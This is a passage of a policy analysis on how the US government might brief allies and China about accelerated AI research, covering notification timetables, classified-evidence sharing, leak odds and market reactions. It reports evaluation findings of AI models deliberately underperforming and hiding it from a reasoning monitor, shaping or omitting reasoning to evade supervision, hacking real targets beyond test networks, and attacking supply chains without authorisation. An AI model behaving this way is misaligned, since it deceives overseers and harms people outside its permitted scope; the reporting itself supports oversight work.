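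AUKUS may have made the French more sceptical, but Burkhard's explanation is enough without it, and Germany was sceptical too despite having no submarine contract to lose. Allies could easily split the same way over an AI warning, accepting that research has sped up but disagreeing about the danger.

The early briefings were still useful. On the day of the invasion the United States announced export controls on technology for Russia, and the EU, Japan, Britain and others were ready with similar ones. Governments that thought an invasion unlikely had spent the winter preparing for it. Allies who doubt an AI warning could also prepare for it. But the measures against Russia took months to prepare, and in the invented case the whole lead is six months.

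### Which allies matter for AI

The first reason to tell Britain early is that it can help test the finding. Its AI Security Institute could tell Washington within a day or two whether the reasoning has an obvious hole, which no one in Beijing could credibly do for the Americans. It could not confirm the estimate in that time, since METR needed eleven weeks. To get this check, Washington would have to tell the British before the text of the warning is final.

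The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment, chips or memory that China wants to buy. They need to be told before Beijing, but only far enough ahead to watch for unusual orders and decide how to handle them. Taiwan matters as much for chips but is far harder to brief, because Beijing claims the island and would take an early American message to Taipei as a provocation. American rules already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so telling Taiwan at the same time as China would do little harm.

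The European Union can demand information from AI developers and fine them under its AI Act, and Washington may want those powers on its side. But telling all 27 governments would be close to a public announcement. If the EU were told last, however, the Dutch government would have to hide the finding from its European partners while it considered export licences.

Host countries such as the United Arab Emirates have data centres to protect, and a trusted warning could help them. But many also do a good deal of business with China, and their cloud companies may have Chinese customers, so they can be told last.

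### How Washington treated allies in 2026

On 12 June, three days before the G7 summit at Evian, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Euronews (2026) reported that the company had to cut off its own foreign employees, and Europeans saw that Washington could withdraw its best technology without notice. Allies learned that the US government considered the models dangerous by losing access to them. President Macron of France said it was good that the Americans recognised the danger, but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said Europe was "not a security risk" in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The National (2026) reported that the summit discussed a remedy that would give "trusted partners"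 broader access to advanced models for cyber defence.

France then tried to set up a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States wanted to wait for its own assessment, though the other six members were willing, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). A White House official called the proposal vague and feared needless bureaucracy. France published only its own summary of the ministers' October meeting and plans to try again in December.

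Meanwhile, Washington was making arrangements with Beijing. The Brussels Times commentary *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* described the September agreement on an incident channel as a sign that Europe was "not part of the conversation". Virkkunen responded four days after the agreement that the EU would keep seeking international safety rules despite American opposition. The EU also offered support for a safety body proposed by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries had backed, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026).

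The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), dated 9 November, recognises the value of governments sharing information on serious incidents and on "other material precursor signals of serious harm". An acceleration notice would fit that description, though the signatories promised only to explore whether they need a mechanism for sharing it. Britain, France, Japan, Canada and the Netherlands signed, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States, Germany and South Korea did not. Britain might therefore hear of an American acceleration from the developer before it heard from the US government.

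Six days later the United States and nine partners signed a pact in San Francisco to protect AI supply chains. Britain and Japan are the only governments on both lists. EU states had objected to vague definitions and a threat to their freedom to regulate (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). A Chinese spokeswoman criticised "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). Yet Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November as planned, which suggests that Beijing can tolerate an American coalition it knows about, though it might react differently to a secret one.

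Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people must take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This concerns every country whose forces fight alongside American ones, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. An ally without a private briefing therefore had to rely on a television interview. Fakti.bg's *Brussels Does Not Comment on Trump's Friendships* reports that the European Commission said little that day about Trump's joint meeting with Xi and Putin. By 2 December, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was naming the United States and China together as countries that had restricted access to frontier technology, according to HotNews.ro's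 *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*.

### Offering allies a share

Allies who expect to be shut out have less reason to enforce American export controls or keep American secrets. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving them a stake in such a project, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly owned communications satellites. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they help make chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, but both it and China could invest later.

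The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds, and the founders together would have 67%. If every shareholder votes, the United States would therefore need support from almost all the other founders, or from shareholders outside the group. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to a kill switch for the data centres.

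Forethought argues that Washington would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. It also lists what allies could threaten if Washington refused, from withholding lithography machines to supplying China instead, and expects such threats to become more plausible once leaders believe that AI able to do nearly all paid work is close. This favors making the offer early, before an ally hears the warning and realizes how much leverage its machines give it. But the draft leaves warnings off its list of major decisions, so allies would have a say in deploying a model but not in whether to tell Beijing about a warning.

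The article is labelled as work in progress, and its author is now less sure that such a project is desirable. An administration that turned down a G7 working group this autumn is also unlikely to share ownership of its best AI. On day 0, Washington could more easily offer to place allied evaluators inside the American developer and give allies early access to its models for defence, much as the G7 discussed in June.

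### A timetable for day 0

In the invented case, Washington could tell everyone who matters within three days.

| Time | Who hears | What Washington asks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–24 | US officials and the developer | One agreed text, with the range of the estimate |
| Hour 24 | Britain | Any error in the reasoning, within a day |
| Hour 48 | The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | A watch on unusual orders for chips and equipment |
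| Hour 66 | The leaders of France, Germany, Canada and Australia, and the Commission president | Nothing yet |
| Hour 72 | China, and Taiwan through the unofficial American office in Taipei | From China, a matching promise of human supervision |
| Hour 73 | Host countries | Better protection for data centres |
| Days 4–10 | All the allies | Their views on joint measures |
| Day 10 | Everyone | Nothing; Washington corrects the estimate |

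Apart from the British check, Washington doesn't consult allies until hour 72; before then it only notifies them. This will annoy some allies, as it annoyed Diefenbaker. France gets six hours' notice, about what de Gaulle had. That might be enough if nobody has asked France to give anything up. If the story leaks on day 2, Washington should tell Beijing at once and abandon the rest of the notification order.

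The developer in this case is working at twice its old pace. Suppose that pace instead keeps doubling every three weeks. The next table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, the developer makes while governments talk.

| Time spent talking | Steady double pace | Pace that doubles every three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks |
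| 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 79 weeks |

Even at the faster rate, almost nothing would be lost by spending two days on briefings, so speed alone is a poor reason to skip the allies. But long consultation becomes impossible. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in November and will return to it on 5 February, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. In that gap of at least ten weeks, the developer would make about a year and a half of ordinary progress.

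Beijing would also have more to fear in the faster case, because the American lead would grow by nearly five months in the first six weeks. Washington would then do better to shorten the schedule towards the 31 hours of 1962 and to send every recipient a new estimate each week. By week three the developer would be working at four times its old pace, so the first notice would be badly out of date.

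## Sharing classified evidence with allies

At hour 24 of the day 0 timetable, Washington gives Britain one day to find errors in the claim that an American developer has doubled its research pace. British experts could do little with the claim alone. How much of the evidence they see depends on whether the developer agrees to share it and on rules for sharing classified information, which governments wrote for intercepted messages and satellite photographs.

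### How intelligence reaches another state

The agency that collects a piece of intelligence normally controls who else may see it. An American agency can mark a report ORCON, for "originator controlled", and anyone who wants to pass it on must then ask that agency. Other markings specify which foreigners may read a report. NOFORN excludes all of them, and REL TO USA, GBR permits foreign release only to Britain. Allies expect the same control over the intelligence they supply. If Britain provided an intercept that supported the day 0 finding, the United States would need British permission to show the intercept to Japan.

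Agencies mostly want to protect their sources, so analysts write some reports in two parts separated by a tear line. Above the line they describe the source, and below it they give the substance at a lower classification. Officials can then detach the lower part and send it abroad. On day 0, analysts might name the developer and describe its internal records above the line, and report below it only that research at one American company had probably doubled in speed.

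The United States shares the most intelligence with the other members of the Five Eyes: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The group grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain on intercepted communications. NATO has its own rules for classified documents, and the United States has separate agreements with countries such as Japan and South Korea. These arrangements suit an AI warning poorly. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea may have to act on export licences within days, but officials following their usual practice would give New Zealand better evidence than any of them.

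### Why evidence about AI research fits the rules badly

American officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. An agency can classify its own analysis of a developer's research, but the developer's records remain commercial secrets. The company is in effect their originator, so Washington would need its consent to show them to a foreigner, and might not get it. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic was fighting the administration in two courts after a dispute over the Pentagon's use of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

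Evidence of AI acceleration is harder for allies to check than intelligence about a common adversary such as Russia, because it concerns the sender's own firms. Allies can compare each other's reports on Russia with their own. French and German services, for example, saw the same Russian troops near Ukraine as the Americans did, and doubted the American warning of an invasion. No allied service has a comparable view of research inside a Californian company, and the Five Eyes usually refrain from spying on one another. American officials also have a commercial reason to withhold evidence, since an ally may want to regulate the developer or build a competitor to it.

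Few foreign officials could judge the evidence if they had it. People with security clearances can rarely tell whether a benchmark index is sound, and the experts who can often work for AI companies. Britain is the main exception. Its AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to the institute's list of updates.

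### A conclusion, a graph or a set of results

Washington would reveal the least by sharing only its conclusion. In June 2026 the intelligence services of five countries warned that AI models capable of destructive cyberattacks on governments and businesses would appear within months, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). A bank could act on that warning by fixing its software sooner, but an ally given only a conclusion can check it only against public facts.

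Conclusions also lose their context easily. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him privately that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that this was an authorised exercise on the government's own networks, which many people who shared the quotation did not realise.

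A graph of research pace gives an ally more to work with, provided it comes with the numbers behind it. Suppose a developer's score on some index rises by 4 points in each of three quarters and by 8 points in the fourth. The pace appears to have doubled. But if each score could be wrong by 2 points either way, the last rise could be as small as 4 or as large as 12, so the pace may not have changed at all, or may have tripled. A British statistician could work this out in minutes from the scores and their margins of error, but not from a smooth curve. They could also check whether the result depends on one model, though not whether the developer chose a flattering index.

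Evaluation results reveal more about a model, and an ally can repeat some of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of Astra's ability to do AI research. Astra scored 78% on one that uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Another measures how well the model writes fast code for OpenAI's own hardware. But an ally couldn't repeat either of these tests without access to OpenAI's systems.

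The other three tests use either small models that Astra trains or improves, or data science competition problems, so an ally with access to Astra could come close to repeating them. For example, PostTrainBench Lite has 12 tasks, each taking up to five hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 12 chips, British testers could finish a run in an afternoon, well within their day.

An ally would also want to see how a model earned its score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it remembered. An official who saw only the score would overrate the model's skill.

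### What British testers did with access to the models

An ally with access to the model itself can choose its own tests. AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI had run the same kinds of cyber tests on AI models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems without relying on Anthropic's figures.

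AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not complete a second simulation involving industrial equipment.

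AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Rudd's private account suggests that it could, but British testers cannot repeat an exercise on American classified networks.

A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The first comparison is weaker evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. The second simulation is better evidence because no model had completed it before.

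These tests could support a warning about what a model can do, but they don't measure how fast its developer works. Low scores may also mislead an ally. AISI found that Mythos was still improving when it reached the spending limit on each attempt, so a tester with less computing power would see a weaker model. Models can also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model. So if the British got lower scores than the Americans on day 0, they could not conclude that Washington had exaggerated.

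AISI's work on Astra also shows how little a tester can do in a short time. Before the September launch, AISI examined whether people could supervise the model by reading its reasoning. Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48% for its predecessor. Without writing out any reasoning, it also had a 50% chance of solving maths competition problems that take people about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for its predecessor was under 4 minutes. A model with both abilities could hide more from a supervisor.

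In an acceleration notice, Washington would be promising that people still supervise the automated research. But AISI did not have time to test Astra as an agent on longer tasks, and made no claim about whether monitoring works overall. In AISI's cyber tests, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long runs.

On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI published a more alarming result. In simulations, Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did, according to AISI's list of updates. A one-day check on day 0 would almost certainly miss a result like this.

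Giving an ally access also risks accidents. In July, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with live internet access, and their agents went beyond the simulated networks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions. OpenAI attributes two of them to its own model, and says AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards to measure its underlying ability. AISI said the actions were aimed at real people and organisations, and announced changes to its security on 1 October. An American official opposed to sharing models with allies could fairly cite this, although American developers had similar failures in the same months.

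### Logs from inside a developer

An ally would need internal records to test whether the pace of research had doubled. With them, British evaluators could take a random sample of research tasks, check how much of each the AI did, and compare the dates of experiments before and after the change. They might also learn why the pace doubled, which Anthropic kept out of METR's published report.

No foreign government is publicly known to have had this kind of access in 2026. It would be easier to arrange if the records never left the developer's office. AISI staff in San Francisco could read them there and send the British government only answers to agreed questions, such as whether the sampled tasks support the claimed share of AI work. The government would then have to trust a handful of its own employees, which is much easier than trusting an American company.

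### Other routes through institutes and regulators

The predecessors of AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and model access. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In a joint assessment published in July 2026, the two institutes found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed leading American models on cyber tasks. That assessment was comparatively easy because Moonshot AI lets anyone download Kimi K3. The two governments would still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model.

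The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, met in Seoul in July to work on best practice in testing. Its published work concerns methods, so it is not a channel for secret evidence. AISI also agreed in May to share research findings with Australia's institute. That agreement would not let Britain forward American evidence to Australia, because the United States, as the originator, would still control its release.

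Since August 2026 the European Commission has had legal powers that the institutes lack. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers mostly don't apply to AI acceleration, because the AI Act does not generally cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal work. The Commission could get documents about a product sold in Europe and still know nothing about the unreleased model that is speeding up research.

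### Which governments got access to Mythos

Before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department, the US cyber defence agency CISA and other senior officials, and the NSA got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Britain had the model through its AI Security Institute (AISI). The European Commission oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, but it learned that it would need American permission to use this one, according to the trade site TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*.

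About 50 organisations had access to Mythos at first. Hindustan Times reported that when Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, the White House objected on security grounds, and some officials feared that the company would run short of computing power for the government's own use. An ally that asks for access to a scarce model may therefore be competing with American agencies for computing power. The objection did not last, and by late May about 200 organisations in 15 countries were using Mythos, according to IBTimes UK, so some foreign companies may have had it before their governments did.

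The US was stricter with the next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its 12 June order against foreign use also applied to foreign governments, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands were alarmed, and some called access to such models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. No one announced an exemption, even for Britain, which had a record of early testing.

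Two weeks later Commerce allowed the release of Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). LB.ua reports that these were more than 100 American companies and institutions. Wider access returned on 1 July after a cyber review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026). AISI was testing Mythos 5 that month. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* warns that abrupt limits on allies encourage them to build their own systems. Such limits also make it harder to ask for trust on day 0, since an ally that lost a model overnight in June may suspect that the warning will be followed by the loss of another.

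### The legal obstacles and how to remove them

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, so an official who sent a developer's records to London without permission would risk prosecution and dismissal. The simplest remedy is for developers to consent in advance. Their agreements with CAISI could name the allied institutes that may see particular kinds of evidence in an emergency. Placing CAISI staff inside the companies, as IFP proposes, would not by itself allow the staff to brief foreigners.

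Export rules create a second barrier, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Fortune (2026) reported that the June order worked this way, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of export controls. A similar order would block a British evaluator in San Francisco from seeing the controlled technology on day 0. Commerce could issue standing licences to allied institutes beforehand, since Britain's check is due within a day and approval of the first American partners took two weeks in June.

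Classification is the easiest obstacle to reduce, because officials control it. They could write the shareable version, or tear line, first and classify only what would reveal a source or a method. Britain could clear a few AISI researchers to read the rest. A shared scale would also help. In June, Anthropic and the White House were drafting a framework to score how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is, according to IBTimes UK's summary of a Politico report. Officials could tell an ally the score without describing the technique, and a scale for research speed could work in the same way.

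The British experts' conclusion would be useful evidence for the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which hear from Washington a day after Britain does and are less able to check the warning themselves. But Britain would decide who could see that conclusion, so when American officials hand over the graph at hour 24, they should ask whether they may share it with the other three governments.

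## Leaks and market reactions

Anyone in London who reads the graph at hour 24 can describe it to a journalist, and so can officials in The Hague, Tokyo and Seoul a day later. Each government that Washington tells adds several people who could leak, because a leader who receives a warning will ask advisers what it means, and they may ask their staff. Some of these people may also have new motives to leak. A Dutch official who opposed further export controls, for example, might make the plan public in the hope of stopping them. Each new government also gives foreign spies another set of offices and computers to search.

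### The arithmetic of a secret

Suppose that 50 people know about the day 0 finding and that each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in any week. The chance of at least one leak within a week is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Over four weeks, it rises to 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

The same calculation shows why the day 0 timetable is so short. Suppose that 20 Americans, including the developer's staff, know from the start, and that each foreign government briefs ten people when it is told. By hour 72, when Washington tells Beijing, 110 people in Washington and the allied governments know, but most have known for less than a day. The chance of a leak before then is about 16%. If Washington instead told all 110 at once and waited two weeks to tell Beijing, the chance would be about 89%.

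The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak, but people leak for shared reasons. Suppose each person's chance of leaking is 0.5% in nine weeks out of ten, and a dispute over export controls raises it to 5.5% in the tenth. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a leak is 22% in an ordinary week and 94% in the bad one, or about 29% overall. The formula therefore overstates the danger in an ordinary week and badly understates it when governments are quarrelling, which is also when a leak would do the most damage.

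People also respond to each other's leaks. A journalist with one hint can call everyone else who might know, and an official who would never have raised the subject may confirm the story. Because the most talkative people tend to talk first, the four-week figure is too high if the same 50 people are still the only ones who know. If they have told their colleagues, it is too low.

One secret of this kind lasted two days. On Tuesday 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, briefed the heads of five large banks on the cyber risks of Claude Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the five, citing people who asked for anonymity. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that two sources had described the meeting to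 reporters by Thursday and that a White House adviser then confirmed it on television. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking per week, the formula gives a 2% chance of a leak among seven people over two days. But many more people knew, including aides, and Anthropic had announced Mythos that same Tuesday, so nobody had a strong reason to keep quiet. Even so, 1% a week looks low for bankers. Meetings that never leaked leave no record like this, so this case cannot show how often secrets last.

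### What a leak would cost

If Chinese officials learn of the doubled pace from the press, they won't get the range of the estimate, the assurance that people still supervise the work, or the offer of a matching promise. They may also learn that Britain and Japan were told first. Allies due to be told later would learn their place in the order. France, scheduled for hour 66, could complain, as it did over AUKUS, that its allies had told it too late.

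People could also trade on the news. An official who expected the warning to frighten investors could bet on a fall in chip shares, at the expense of whoever took the other side. If the developer has sold shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November, American securities law would not let it sell new shares while it concealed a finding that mattered to investors. Its lawyers might therefore insist on publication before the diplomats were ready.

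After a leak, the public might panic, and officials would then spend the week reassuring voters and banks when they should be talking to Beijing. If people were unconcerned instead, ministers would have an easier time, but hospitals and power companies that had ignored the leaked story would probably give less attention to the official warning.

### How markets have reacted to AI news

The largest reaction to a single AI model came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The fall cut the company's value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. The cause was fairly clearly investors' fear that DeepSeek's cheap methods would reduce demand for chips, because shares in other AI chip designers and in companies that sell electricity to data centres also fell sharply that day. DeepSeek had released its R1 model a week earlier, but many more people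 noticed it over the weekend, when the company's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia recovered about 9% the next day. An official warning could move markets in the same way even if every figure in it was already public.

The reactions to Mythos were smaller. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally exposed draft documents about the model (Sharecast News, *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model*, 2026). The next day, a fund that holds cybersecurity shares fell about 3% (RTTNews, *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report*, 2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1% the same day, according to the news digest ThreatCluster (*Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*, 2026), so about two percentage points of the fund's fall were specific to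 the sector.

Cybersecurity shares fell again on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that Zscaler fell 11.4% and CrowdStrike 7.5% while the broad indexes rose, which rules out a general sell-off. But analysts had been arguing about Zscaler's prospects, and markets usually respond to public announcements in less than two days, so Mythos may not explain the whole fall.

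Investors may also have misread the news. They feared that AI would replace security software, but by June Mythos had increased demand for it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026). CrowdStrike's shares still fell 7% in one day because its forecasts disappointed investors who had expected more. A finance ministry could easily prepare for the wrong market reaction to an AI warning.

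Market falls that coincide with news of AI acceleration can have other causes. On 5 November, the day METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the companies in the S&P 500 lost $3 trillion in value. AsiaOne's *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026) attributes the fall to doubts about spending on data centres and to the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, which investors thought would bring tighter regulation. Shares in Asian chipmakers had already been falling the day before METR published. Analysts gave similar reasons when the S&P 500 fell another 3.7% on 20 November, according to National Herald's *Asian stocks slide as AI investment fears deepen* (2026). There is no clean measurement of how markets react to news of AI acceleration itself, and investors may not have reacted to it.

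The clearest reaction to a government warning came in December, after a weekend of rumours. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer drew attention to a new group of cryptographers that planned to review code-breaking discoveries. Hours later, the organiser of a workshop at MIT renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion" (The Straits Times, *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*). Social media users concluded that AI had broken RSA-2048, which protects online banking, and Elon Musk said he had heard the same. On Monday Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Anthropic's shares rose 15% amid the rumours (Metz, *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*). That evening the company announced a purely theoretical weakness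 in a different kind of encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers.

Two days later, the NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to upgrade their encryption at once. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in systems now in use, which an official said were separate from Anthropic's published result. US agencies added in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, still fell nearly 15%, from close to $60,000 to just below $51,000.

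The NSA's warning probably caused most of that fall. An analyst at the investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling to it "in significant part", according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). But Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*, describes two other events that frightened investors. Someone moved 200 bitcoins untouched for 17 years, which looked like theft but was probably a long-time owner moving them to a safer wallet. The head of the internet company Cloudflare also told people to assume that the type of encryption bitcoin uses was affected. The price had already been falling for a year, according to Tangermann's *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (2026). Global News' *Bitcoin price plummets as encryption cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Ether, another cryptocurrency that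 relies on the same type of encryption, was down only about 5% when bitcoin was down almost 12%, a gap that fear about encryption alone does not easily explain.

### Whether it would be safer to publish at once

Some would say that Washington should publish its warning as soon as it is confident, because a secret likely to leak within weeks isn't worth keeping. The December episode offers some support for this view. While Anthropic stayed silent, rumours spread that were worse than the truth. Roberts reports that after the government spoke, Cloudflare brought forward its deadline for full protection from 2029 to 2027, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase declared an internal emergency. Publication also gives everyone the news at the same time, which leaves insiders less time to trade on it and Beijing less reason to suspect a private plan.

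But the government's statement was vague, and people again filled in the missing details. An acceleration notice would also have to be vague about the method. Publication would also make it embarrassing for Chinese leaders to act on the warning, as Putin's scorn for the public warning in 2024 suggests.

An accidental leak could sometimes do more good than a long silence, for example if officials were withholding evidence that an AI agent was still at large. If the warning is about a trend, a few days of secrecy followed by a short public statement is probably better. Washington could write the statement before it briefs anyone and publish it early if the story leaks.

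### Rules for secrets that move markets

Finance ministries and central banks already handle secrets of this kind. Their tools work less well once foreigners know.

| Tool | What it does | Whether it reaches foreign officials |
|---|---|---|
| List of people with access | Shows investigators who knew, and when | Only if their own government keeps a list and shares it |
| Trading ban | Stops insiders from profiting | Under their own country's law; Washington can ask for a promise but cannot easily enforce it |
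| Release outside market hours | Gives investors time to read the news before they trade | Yes, though bitcoin never stops trading |
| Advance contact between central banks | Lets them prepare emergency lending together | Yes, for the central bankers involved |
| Trading halt | Interrupts a panic | Yes, for anyone who trades on that exchange |

A list of the people with early access helps investigators after a leak but doesn't prevent one. Until July 2017, a long list of British ministers and officials could see economic statistics before publication. Economists found that shortly before the figures came out, the pound tended to move in the direction they implied, and that this pattern faded after the statistics office ended early access.

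American trading bans depend on a duty to keep the information confidential. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress and federal employees owe this duty, but it does not cover a Dutch minister. European Union law bars anyone with inside information from trading on it, whatever their job, but the information must be "precise", and a lawyer could argue that an estimate ranging from 1.3 to 3 is not. American prosecutors could try to use general fraud law against a foreigner who traded in New York, but a serving diplomat would have immunity. In 2011 Chinese courts jailed employees of the statistics bureau and the central bank for giving unreleased economic data to people in the securities industry, but Beijing would be less keen to prosecute someone for profiting from an American secret.

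A government can also be an investor. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, and insider-trading rules would not easily stop the state from changing its investments after a briefing. This is another reason to tell host countries last, at about the time the news becomes public.

Releasing the warning when markets are closed protects against trading, whatever the trader's nationality. President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold on the evening of Sunday 15 August 1971, after about fifteen advisers had worked on the plan at Camp David over the weekend. The plan stayed secret, and no American market was open. But Japan's prime minister learned of it only minutes beforehand, and Japan kept its currency market open and spent billions of dollars defending the old exchange rate.

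Central banks can respond better to market reactions if they talk to each other first. On Sunday 19 March 2023, when UBS agreed to take over the failing bank Credit Suisse, six central banks jointly announced extra supplies of dollars before Asian markets opened. On day 0, the Federal Reserve could ask the other central banks to have staff ready on Sunday evening without telling them why.

Trading halts are a last resort. AsiaOne reports that South Korea stopped share trading for 20 minutes in November after its main index fell more than 8%. Later that month it briefly halted automated selling and prepared an $8 billion fund to steady the market, according to The News International's *Asian stock markets tumble as AI bubble fears hammer Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). A halt gives people time to read an announcement properly, but it doesn't help if the announcement leaves out what they need to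 know.

The day 0 timetable would fit into a weekend. If the first 24 hours began at 5 p.m. on a Thursday in Washington, the United States would tell Britain on Friday, an hour after the New York exchanges closed. It would tell the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea on Saturday, and Beijing at 5 p.m. on Sunday, which is early Monday in China. Washington could brief the host countries and publish its statement at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before Tokyo opened. If the agency reached its conclusion on a Monday, waiting until Thursday would add about 8 percentage points to the chance of a leak, assuming the same 20 Americans knew. That added risk is probably acceptable if the trend is steady, but not if the pace is still accelerating.

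## Allied controls on chips and computing power after a warning

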